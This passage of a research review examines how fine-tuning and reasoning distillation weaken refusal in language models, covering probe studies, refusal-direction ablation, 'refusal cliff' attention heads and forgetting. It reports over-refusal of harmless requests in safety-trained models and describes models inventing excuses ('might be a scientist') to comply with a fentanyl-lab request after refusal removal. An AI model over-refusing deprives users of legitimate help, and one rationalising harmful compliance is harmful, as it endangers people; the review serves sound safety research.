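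Developers can also teach an existing reasoning model to use its trace for safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains models on safety reasoning they generated themselves. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average of two rates, harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests, from 19.6% to 4.5%, with little effect on reasoning ability. When Ri and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-8B with harder prompts, harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of those harmless requests, so some of the safety these models gain from reasoning comes from refusing too readily.

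## Whether the internal basis of refusal is removed or suppressed

OpenThinker-7B refuses most harmful requests again when it answers without a reasoning trace, so distillation can't have removed everything that refusal depends on. Its behaviour alone doesn't show which parts survived. To find out, researchers have examined the activations of fine-tuned models.

### Recognising, deciding and acting

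A model that stops refusing could have lost any of three things:

| What the model lost | What happens with a request for a phishing email | Where researchers look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | The model processes it like any other writing task | Last token of the request |
| Deciding to refuse | The model represents it as harmful but is inclined to answer | Last token before the response |
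| Acting on the decision | The model is inclined to refuse at first, then answers | End of the reasoning trace |

Deciding and acting nearly coincide in a chat model, but hundreds of tokens can separate them in a reasoning model.

Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse also appear at different tokens. *HARC* (2026) describes finding the refusal direction by doing the subtraction at a token after the request, among the markers that signal the switch to the model's turn. The same subtraction at the last token of the request gives a separate harmfulness direction.

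Cao and colleagues found that, in the original chat models, the probe just before the answer flagged 97–99% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, but also 47–83% of harmless requests written to sound harmful, which chat models often refuse. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 1–6% of those harmless requests, but also only 27–51% of the harmful ones. The probe before the answer therefore seems to measure the model's inclination to refuse, while the probe at the end of the request more closely reflects the request's content.

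### Why a frozen probe is the stricter test

A probe fitted before fine-tuning and then frozen can fail afterward, even when a newly fitted probe succeeds. Suppose one activation in a chat model is about 10 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and a probe classifies any value above 5 as harmful. If fine-tuning moves this information to another activation, a new probe will detect it but the frozen one will not. The model's later layers might also fail to detect it if they learned to use the first activation and fine-tuning did not adjust them.

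Fine-tuning could also shrink the difference from 10 to 4. A new probe would simply lower its threshold. The frozen probe would still score every harmful request above every harmless one, but all of them would now fall below its threshold. Cao and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the two groups as well as their ranking:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

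The two $\mu$ are the probe's average scores on harmful and harmless requests, and $s$ is the spread of scores within the groups. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the groups as well as before.

### 138 fine-tuned models

Besides their 105 LoRA models, Cao and colleagues tested 15 versions of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 18 models in which they updated all the weights. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 models.

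At the last token of the request, the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests was 0.97 to 1.13 times its original size in every model, including a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. The gap stayed about the same even though, in the models with weakened refusal, the activations had shifted by a median of about half the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

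At the last token before the answer, the models with weakened refusal retained a median of 0.38 of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 0.87 in the others. Across all 138 models, the more harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). The scores of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests had not moved. The gap between the average scores shrank to 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives a retention of about 0.41, close to the measured median.

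The probe's scores also tracked which requests a model answered. The scores are scaled so that the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1. Requests that fine-tuned models still refused had a median score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for those they answered. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 and the model answered it, while a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1 and was refused. The original model's scores hardly predicted which requests would be answered after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did more than make models answer requests that were already borderline.

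Most of the internal change came before most of the change in behaviour. After 200 training examples, retention in the runs that ended with weakened refusal had already fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This delay makes sense if a request has to lose much of its refusal signal before the model complies.

Other probes help to separate lost information from information that has only moved. The table gives median retention.

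| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted to each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen, tested on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen, for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe raised retention at the token before the answer from 0.38 to 0.67, so nearly half of the information that seemed lost there is still present in a different form. A new linear probe can't recover the rest, so "suppressed" and "removed" each describe part of what happened.

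The length probe is a control, since a request's length has nothing to do with harm. It also got worse just before the answer, even in models that kept refusing. Any training on new answers probably disturbs the token where the answer begins. But the harmfulness probe declined more than the length probe in models whose refusal weakened, and less in models that kept refusing, so general disturbance doesn't explain the whole pattern.

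The results at the end of the request are near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests mostly came from different datasets, which a probe can to some extent tell apart by style. On requests from other sources, the models with weakened refusal retained 0.84, so fine-tuning may have reduced recognition slightly.

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The drop before the answer could cause compliance or be an early sign of an answer the model is already preparing. The drop also appears before the end of the network. The models with weakened refusal diverged from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, whereas the patching experiments by Guo and colleagues pointed mainly to the final layer.

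These results come from models that answer immediately. None of the five datasets contains long reasoning traces, and Cao and colleagues turned off thinking in the Qwen3 models. They also fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same datasets. The frozen probe retained 1.01–1.04 at the end of the request, and 0.60–0.70 at the start of the trace after fine-tuning on the instruction datasets. But they fitted that probe after DeepSeek had distilled the model, so it can't show what that distillation changed.

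### Recognition in DeepSeek's students

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted a probe to each of four pretrained models and used it unchanged on the distilled student that DeepSeek had trained from that model. The requests came from XSTest, in which harmful and harmless requests share alarming words, such as one about killing a person and one about killing a Python process.

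The table shows the probe's AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows how far the direction from harmless to harmful requests rotated.

| Starting checkpoint | AUC before distillation | AUC in the student | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° |
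| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° |

Distillation barely changed the probe's accuracy, although it rotated the direction by more than 30 degrees. If the two groups formed round clouds and only the rotation mattered, the frozen probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation that a new probe could find, or 82–86% here. It actually kept 88–98%, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe doesn't use. Directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so distillation doesn't seem to change the representation of harm more than others.

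This is good evidence that models still recognize harm after distillation, but weak evidence that they still refuse. The probes also worked on the pretrained models, which had no safety training. Such models don't consistently refuse, so decodable information about harm is not enough to make a model refuse.

The probes also respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they flagged 29–42% in the pretrained models and 38–68% in the students. Tsatsos did not measure whether any of the models refused.

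### Students trained on reasoning traces

Zhu and colleagues probed the Qwen2.5 students they trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Their probe for harm was about 98% accurate before and after distillation. Their probe for the model's decision, fitted only on 300 harmful requests, fell to the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the students still detect harm but fail at the decision.

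The decision probe had little accuracy above chance to lose. Before distillation, the 3B model refused 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" was right 91% of the time, and the probe had only 26 examples of compliance to learn from. At the first layer where the probe beat that guess, the margin was less than one percentage point. The student still refused about 80% of the requests, so a probe at chance doesn't mean that the student refused at random.

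Zhu and colleagues fitted new probes to each student instead of freezing the original ones, so the 98% figure comes from the less strict test. Tsatsos's study used frozen probes and provides some of the missing evidence, though for different students.

The decision probe may also have been applied too early. It used the last token of the prompt, after which an ordinary chat model immediately begins to answer or refuse. The 3B student wrote a trace for 46% of the harmful requests and the 7B student for 60%, so whether they refused may often have been determined later. Ri and colleagues could predict refusal at the first token of the trace in four other reasoning models, which counts against this explanation, but those models were trained differently. The 14B student almost never wrote a trace and kept its refusal, and the peak accuracy of its decision probe rose slightly, from 95% to 97%.

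The traces also suggest that the students recognise harm. In 67% of the harmful answers that followed a trace, the trace mentioned safety or ethics.

The 3B student seems to have lost some of what it knew about safety, so a failure to decide doesn't fully explain why it refuses less. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions that test safety knowledge rather than willingness to help, fell from 69.1% to 57.9%. The 7B student's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.5%. A general decline in ability is an unlikely cause of the 3B student's drop, since its score on graduate-level science questions fell by only about one point.

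The answer format could also have lowered the SafetyBench scores, but it is probably not the main cause. The test allowed 16 tokens per answer, too few for a student that starts with a reasoning trace. However, another version of the 3B student, trained with a safety penalty, wrote a trace for every HEx-PHI request and still scored 69.6% on SafetyBench.

Even if the loss of knowledge is real, it may have little to do with refusal. Gemma 3 4B's SafetyBench accuracy fell by eight points after the model was trained on the same kind of data, but it answered fewer harmful requests than before.

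### Holding the refusal signal in place

To test whether the internal shift matters, Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent it during distillation. They paired each of 520 harmful requests once with a stock refusal and once with a compliant response. For each layer, they then subtracted the chat model's mean activation on the compliant responses from its mean on the refusals to get a safety direction. Both versions contain the same request, so this direction captures the difference between refusing and complying rather than whether a request is harmful.

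They measured how far training moved the activations along the direction $\hat S_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and added the squared movement to the training loss:

$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{student}} - h_\ell^{\text{chat}})\cdot \hat S_\ell, \qquad L = L_{\text{distillation}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2$$

$h_\ell$ is the activation, $M$ is the set of penalised layers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was computed on the distillation data, so the training contained no harmful requests or refusals.

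| | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful compliance | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 3B, responses with a trace | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| 3B, harmful share of those responses | – | 42% | 10% |
| 7B, harmful compliance | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| 7B, responses with a trace | 0% | 60% | 18% |
| 7B, harmful share of those responses | – | 39% | 42% |

The penalty brought harmful compliance back to about the original level in both students. This result is stronger evidence than a probe because the penalty changed behaviour. But neither student simply regained its old way of refusing. The 7B student wrote far fewer traces, and those led to harmful answers about as often as before.

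The 3B result is less reassuring. The student got stuck in repetitive reasoning in 181 of its 300 responses, and Zhu and colleagues count all of these as refusals, though 56 contained some harmful content. Only 89 responses were ordinary refusals, with or without reasoning first.

Zhu and colleagues propose that distillation causes the shift because reasoning conflicts with safety. They computed a reasoning direction from incorrect to correct solutions and found that it pointed slightly away from the safety direction in most layers. The cosine between the two directions averaged about 0.13 in absolute value, so the overlap is small. The model wrote the incorrect solutions, but the correct ones were reference solutions, so the reasoning direction may partly reflect differences in style.

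The measured shifts don't clearly support this explanation either. In the most affected layers, distillation moved the 7B student's activations on harmful requests towards compliance, but the 3B student's shifts changed sign from layer to layer and averaged almost zero. Zhu and colleagues also report positive correlations between a request's shift and its change in harmfulness (0.475 for 3B and 0.277 for 7B), which they interpret to mean that harmfulness increased more when activations moved further from refusal. But they define a move away from refusal as negative, so that interpretation would require a negative correlation unless they subtracted the later harmfulness score from the earlier one. They don't specify the order.

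### The refusal cliff

In a reasoning model, the refusal signal could also persist through most of the reasoning trace and then disappear. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports this pattern in poorly aligned reasoning models. The researchers trained a probe to separate harmful requests that a model refused from harmless requests that it answered. They then used the probe's output at every token of the trace as a refusal score.

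In these models, the score rose early in the trace and stayed high, comparable to the score in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, around the marker that closes the trace, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. Well-aligned reasoning models showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

To find the cause, the researchers isolated the output of each attention head at the point of the drop and ran it through the probe. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students originally gave harmful answers to 31–32% of the requests in JailbreakBench. Setting the output of 3% of the heads to zero cut this rate to below 10%.

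The probe's high score during the trace may not mean that the model intends to refuse. In the probe's training data, every refused request was harmful and every answered request was harmless, so the probe could have learned to detect harm rather than refusal. The researchers also trained it only on the final token after the trace, which makes its low score there more trustworthy than its high score during the trace.

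The experiments on opening sentences support this reading. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the trace often determined whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused or complied, at least on prompts where it sometimes did each. If the first sentence has already led the student to comply, a high score hundreds of tokens later more likely reflects recognition of harm than a decision to refuse. Comparing traces on harmful requests that end in refusal with those that end in compliance would distinguish recognizing harm from deciding to refuse.

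Removing the heads is a causal test, but some of the apparent improvement could come from damaged text. The researchers count every response that isn't harmful as a refusal, and they warn that removing many heads can make the output collapse.

It is also unclear whether distillation created these heads. The DeepSeek students in the study did not start from chat models, so distillation had no earlier refusal training to suppress. Finding the same heads in s1.1 or OpenThinker, but not in their starting checkpoints, would be much better evidence that distillation created them.

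### Beyond a single refusal direction

Much of this work assumes that a single direction captures refusal, but removing that direction reduces refusal less in reasoning models than in chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested two versions of the direction, one computed from the tokens just before the reasoning trace and the other from the trace itself.

Refusal in reasoning models may therefore involve several directions, or share more of its internal computation with reasoning. In either case, a single direction could miss part of what distillation changes. Penalizing changes along that direction could also interfere with reasoning, which might be why the 3B student got stuck in loops.

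An example from Yamaguchi and colleagues also bears on the cause of self-jailbreaking. After they removed the refusal direction from GPT-OSS-20B, the model complied with the request about a fentanyl laboratory, and its trace included the suggestion that the user "might be a scientist or an entrepreneur". Yong and Bach found similar excuses in students trained on maths, but this model had received no further training. This is a single, selected example, but it fits their hypothesis that the excuses follow from a greater inclination to comply.

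## Whether refusal is forgotten faster than other trained skills

Refusal is only one of the abilities a model can lose during further training. A neural network that learns a new task often gets worse at older ones, because the new training changes weights that the older tasks depend on. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing some of the old training data into the new.

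Some researchers think refusal is unusually easy to lose. It depends heavily on the first few tokens of a response, and Guo and colleagues found that harmless training made refusal far more sensitive to weight changes than a trained skill at answering science questions. Others see refusal as one of many trained behaviours, any of which would fade without rehearsal. If refusal is unusually easy to lose, it should weaken more than other trained behaviours in the same student, rather than by a roughly similar amount.

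### Four students before and after distillation

Zhao and colleagues provide the best data for this comparison, because they tested four students and their starting checkpoints on several skills. Refusal is the share of StrongREJECT requests that a model declined. IFEval measures instruction following with prompts that make checkable demands, such as ending with a certain phrase. LiveBench here covers language, data analysis and instruction following, and MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the starting score.

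| Student | Refusal | IFEval | LiveBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 → 37.3 (−61%) | 67.8 → 34.2 (−50%) | 36.3 → 20.8 (−43%) | 54.4 → 39.0 (−28%) |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 → 46.0 (−52%) | 77.3 → 54.2 (−30%) | 53.9 → 45.5 (−16%) | 67.1 → 58.1 (−13%) |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0 → 49.4 (−48%) | 77.3 → 37.3 (−52%) | 53.9 → 34.4 (−36%) | 67.1 → 43.8 (−35%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6 → 89.2 (−7%) | 89.8 → 76.9 (−14%) | 60.3 → 54.1 (−10%) | 70.5 → 71.6 (+1%) |

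The text of the paper puts s1.1-32B's loss on IFEval at 47.38%, but the scores in its table give 51.7%.

s1.1-32B lost about half of its refusal and about half of its instruction following. The two OpenThinker students lost proportionally more refusal, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost proportionally less. So refusal is not always the first thing to go, although in the first three students it fell much further than knowledge did.

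Refusal and instruction following also don't decline at the same rate. OpenThinker-32B, which was trained on over a hundred times as many examples as s1.1-32B, ended up with about the same refusal rate but kept far more of its instruction following. One possible reason is that training on many maths and code problems gives a student model practice in delivering answers in the required form, but not in refusing.

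### How the scale changes the ranking

A refusal rate is hard to compare with an IFEval score because IFEval gives no partial credit, while a clumsily worded refusal can still count. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered the request with five suitable steps, but the response failed because it added the word "the" to a closing sentence whose wording the user had specified.

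The starting scores also differ, and which skill is forgotten faster depends on how one adjusts for this. The table below compares refusal with instruction following in three ways. Each cell gives the loss of refusal, then the loss on IFEval. The log-odds are calculated from the overall rates, not from the opening tokens.

| Student | Percentage points | Share of starting score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
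| OpenThinker-7B | 57.9 / 33.6 | 61% / 50% | 3.5 / 1.4 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 49.0 / 23.1 | 52% / 30% | 3.1 / 1.1 |
| s1.1-32B | 45.6 / 39.9 | 48% / 52% | 3.0 / 1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 6.5 / 12.9 | 7% / 14% | 1.0 / 1.0 |

As a share of its starting score, s1.1-32B lost slightly more instruction following than refusal. Measured in log-odds, it lost much more refusal, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost the same amount of both. Shares are the right measure if the model is equally likely to start failing any prompt it used to handle correctly, and log-odds are right if training shifts the model's tendency by the same amount on every prompt. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for these student models.

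Which of two refusal tests shows the larger loss can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting rate. On the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, s1.1-32B's refusal rate fell from 13.3% to 4.9%, a loss of 8 points, or 63% of the starting rate. On StrongREJECT, it fell by 46 points, or 48% of the starting rate.

A difference between two averages can also hide losses. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed 23% of the IFEval prompts, so its students could learn to pass some of those while forgetting how to pass others, and the average would show only the net change. The model refused 95% of the StrongREJECT requests, so new refusals could offset a loss of at most 5 percentage points.

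### Knowledge about safety and willingness to refuse

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, avoid this problem by following individual questions. They count the share $F$ of multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, then subtract the share that lucky guesses would produce:

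$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the accuracies before and after training, and $k$ is the number of options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 2 percentage points. A similar correction to the starting accuracy gives the most a model could forget.

By this measure, s1.1-32B forgot 3.9 of a possible 74.3 points (5%) across 12 benchmarks, and it gained 6.2 points on questions it had previously got wrong. OpenThinker-7B forgot 12.6 of 62.0 (20%) and gained 7.7. The percentages forgotten were similar in the category that covers safety, ethics and truthfulness, where s1.1-32B forgot 4.5 of 64.5 points (7%) and OpenThinker-7B forgot 8.6 of 50.0 (17%).

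The questions in this category test what a model knows about safety, not whether it refuses. The same two students lost 48% and 61% of their refusal. This agrees with the probe studies, in which fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests. It also means that safety knowledge is a poor measure of refusal, because a model can keep that knowledge and still refuse less.

Much of s1.1-32B's 35% drop on MMLU-Pro was probably not lost knowledge, so it may not contradict Harmon and colleagues' results for that model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's reasoning trace with a GPT-4o summary of it, MMLU-Pro accuracy rose from 43.8% to 69.6%, slightly above the starting checkpoint's 67.1%. GPT-4o may have repaired some of the reasoning as it summarised, but a summary of the student's own trace would be unlikely to restore so much accuracy if the knowledge were gone. OpenThinker-7B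 gained less than four points from the same change, which fits Harmon and colleagues' finding that it forgot more.

Instruction following and refusal also respond differently when the student skips its reasoning. With an empty thinking block, both OpenThinker models recovered most of their refusal, but the IFEval score, which measures instruction following, fell from 54.2% to 37.3% for OpenThinker-32B and barely changed for OpenThinker-7B. Because the same change in format restored only refusal, distillation probably did not wear away every trained behaviour in the same way.

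### Refusal beside other habits

It is better to compare refusal with other habits that developers taught after pretraining. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured many of these habits in seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training the models on legal or medical data mixed with general data. They tested both ordinary fine-tuning on about 60,000 examples and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and compares the model throughout with a frozen copy of the original. They measured refusal with 200 HarmBench requests.

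After DPO on the legal data, refusal was among the more fragile behaviours in the Llama models, which lost 7.1% of their original refusal rate but 1.2% of their reasoning score. It was among the more stable behaviours in the Qwen models, which lost only 1.1% of their refusal but 5.3% of their accuracy in using tools.

Ordinary fine-tuning did much more damage overall, and some of the largest changes were in style. Answers became 36% less wordy in the Llama models and 39% in Gemma, and the use of formatting such as bullet points fell by more than 40% in both. This may not count as forgetting, since a model trained on short, plain answers has learned to write them. The same applies to refusal if the training data teaches a model to answer everything.

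The fine-tuned models also declined more often when a task lacked some of the necessary information. Attempts at these tasks fell by 17.5% in the Llama models and 54.9% in Gemma. So training does not weaken every kind of refusal, and a model can decline more often in one setting without becoming safer in another.

Thede and colleagues found little sign that a model that lost a lot of one of these behaviours also lost a lot of the others, which should usually happen if they all decayed through one process. For two-thirds of the pairs of abilities, the correlation between the changes was below 0.3 in absolute value, and the median was 0.21. Noise in the measurements would weaken any correlation, but these values still suggest that what a model forgets depends more on the model and the data than on a general rate of decay.

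They also compared training on legal data with training on an equal amount of Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset. Models refused fewer unsafe requests after training on Tulu 3. Cao and colleagues similarly found that open-ended instructions weakened refusal more than narrow tasks did.

These are all relative changes, so a drop of the same number of points looks smaller when the starting score is higher. A 10-point drop is an 11% loss from a score of 95, but a 20% loss from a score of 50. Since chat models usually start with high refusal rates, *CapTrack* may make refusal look more stable than it is.

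### What a fair test would hold fixed

Developers may have taught refusal and instruction following at different stages, with different methods and very different numbers of examples. Distillation on a maths dataset also gives the model some practice at following instructions but none at refusing, because the dataset contains plenty of instructions and nothing to refuse.

To test whether refusal is especially easy to forget, researchers could teach one chat model several new habits, using the same number of examples and the same training method for each. The habits might be refusing a new category of harmful request, declining questions about gardening in the same words, and ending every answer about cookery with a fixed sentence. Once the model did all three equally reliably, the researchers would distil maths solutions into it and test each habit every few updates. If both kinds of refusal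 disappeared before the cookery habit, the weakness would lie in declining requests generally. If only the refusal of harmful requests disappeared, the weakness would have something to do with harm. Testing often would show how quickly each habit faded, whereas Zhao and colleagues' scores come from the end of training and show only how much each student lost.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closer to such a test than most because they taught the older skill themselves. They used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 56.6% to 73.0%, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 coding examples. Its coding improved, but its maths accuracy fell to 42.3%, well below where it had started. Maths is unrelated to safety, yet the model lost 42% of its trained score, not far from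 the share of refusal that s1.1-32B lost. Some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model presents its answers.

Another of their experiments favours the special-weakness view. They taught a Mistral chat model to refuse, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K. Its safety dropped more sharply than that of the Qwen models they tested, while its IFEval score rose from 34.4% to 38.0% and its MMLU accuracy barely changed. But its score on a coding test fell by about a quarter, from 32.3% to 24.4%. Refusal was also the newest of these behaviours and was trained on only 2,000 prompts, which may explain its fragility.

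### Learning rate and distance from the starting model

The size of the update affects every skill. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to refuse, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with various learning rates, with and without LoRA. They measured how much each model changed by the KL divergence per token between its predictions before and after fine-tuning. As the divergence grew, safety and helpfulness scores both fell, and helpfulness almost collapsed near 0.3. Larger models lost less in this study, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size.

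Learning rate is the most direct way to control this distance. When Thede and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA at rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, higher rates made the model better at legal tasks but worse at keeping its other abilities. Raising the LoRA rank, which updates more weights, had the same two effects. Lowering the learning rate or rank can therefore protect refusal, but the student will probably learn less from the teacher.

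The training method matters as well as the learning rate. With the same learning rate, number of examples and mix of subjects, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average *CapTrack* score by 12.7%, while DPO lowered it by 2.7%.

The size of the weight update can help explain why one student model loses more than another, but not why one skill declines more than another in the same student, since both skills depend on the same changed weights.

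Sabbaghi and colleagues went on to train models that would lose less when someone fine-tuned them later. Their method maximises the worst average reward that any model within a distance $\rho$ could receive. For small distances, this is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

where $r$ is the reward for a response. The second term penalises inconsistency. A model that usually refuses but sometimes answers can lose its refusal through a small shift towards responses it already gives, while a model that refuses every time has no such responses nearby.

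The method preserved more refusal after harmless fine-tuning. It also preserved more maths skill, with maths accuracy after fine-tuning on coding examples at 64.5%, compared with 42.3% without it. One setting, which controls how strongly the method penalises low rewards, had to change between the two skills, and its best value was ten times larger for maths. The theory predicts roughly this difference, because rewards varied about ten times as much in maths as in safety training. The same theory of forgetting worked for both skills without any special assumption about refusal.

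### Training on another model's text

In distillation, unlike in many other kinds of training, the student learns from text it did not write. A teacher's solutions are therefore off-policy data, while text sampled from the model being trained is on-policy data. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether off-policy data makes forgetting worse in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Some models learned to imitate correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a method close to capability distillation. Others learned from their own attempts through reinforcement learning.

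On Countdown, imitating the teacher raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 10.4 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 29.2 points. Reinforcement learning raised its Countdown accuracy by 29.2 points without lowering that average. The other tasks include two safety datasets, but Chen and colleagues average them with the rest, so the drop in refusal may have been larger or smaller than 29 points. Imitating the Countdown solutions did make Qwen worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat responses with GPT-4's, fell from 36.5% to 0.4%, compared with 34.6% after reinforcement learning.

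The usual explanation starts from what the two methods minimise. Write $\pi^*$ for the ideal model and $\pi_\theta$ for the one in training:

$$\text{imitation: } \sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

Imitation has to raise the probability of every response in the data, including those the student would almost never write, and this lowers the probability of the student's current responses. Reinforcement learning only reweights responses that the student already produces, so it can strengthen a correct solution without moving the student towards the teacher's phrasing. In a toy simulation that used bell curves to represent an old and a new skill, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left the old skill largely intact, but that it caused forgetting too when they moved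 the new skill far enough away.

The main problem may not be that the teacher wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues also trained models to imitate correct answers that the models themselves had written before training began. The table shows the average performance loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Teacher's answers | Own earlier answers | Reinforcement learning |
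|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction following | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Averaged over the six rows, the teacher's answers cost 21 points and the models' own earlier answers cost 17. In three rows the models' own answers did more harm. What matters more seems to be whether the text is fresh. On average, training a model on its own unselected, newly sampled responses doesn't change it at all, because

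$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

All the learning then comes from selecting the correct responses. After some updates, the model has changed but the saved responses have not, so their effects no longer cancel out. When Chen and colleagues had models write new responses at the start of each pass through the data, imitation caused little or no forgetting.

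Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the models trained to imitate answers then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. KL divergence from the starting model correlated only moderately with the average loss, at 0.52.

Fresh data is hard to get for distillation. People use a teacher because the student can't solve the problems, and a student that never finds a correct solution has none of its own to learn from.

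### Reinforcement learning and the loss of refusal

If off-policy text were the only cause, models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning should keep refusing harmful requests, and some do. The 2025 study of models rewarded for verifiable answers found no loss of safety on five benchmarks. Thede and colleagues trained three models on legal data with reinforcement learning and found only minor changes in default behaviours, which include refusal.

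However, the two models trained with reinforcement learning in Yong and Bach's test make excuses for complying, though they may have done so before that training. Sabbaghi and colleagues provide cleaner evidence: when they used reinforcement learning to make models more helpful, with each model learning from its own responses, safety fell. Such on-policy data limits accidental damage, but it doesn't protect a behaviour that the reward discourages. Rewarding correct maths answers doesn't directly discourage refusal, which may be why the results for maths look better.

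Part of the problem may be that models reason before answering, which can reduce refusals even in a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Qwen's developers trained QwQ-32B this way, at large scale. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it refused 95.0% of the StrongREJECT requests, the same share as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and about twice that of the two 32B students. There is no score for QwQ from before that training, and its developers may also have trained it on safety. On WildJailbreak, however, it refused 10.7% of the prompts when it reasoned first and 59.7% with an empty thinking block.

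## How many safety examples keep refusal in place

Rehearsal, the usual remedy for forgetting, also works for refusal. A distiller can mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe responses, into the maths and code data. Plotting the student's harmful compliance rate against the number of safety examples shows how many are needed to protect refusal, but it doesn't necessarily show why the student lost it.

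### Fifty examples among a thousand

Yong and Bach ran the most direct test, using safety examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 requests with reasoning traces that check each request against AI companies' usage policies. In one example, a user asks where to hire a hacker to break into Walmart's customer database. The trace cites the policy on criminal behaviour, and the response is a one-sentence refusal. Yong and Bach added between 5% and 50% of STAR-1 (50 to 500 examples) to the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again with the original settings.

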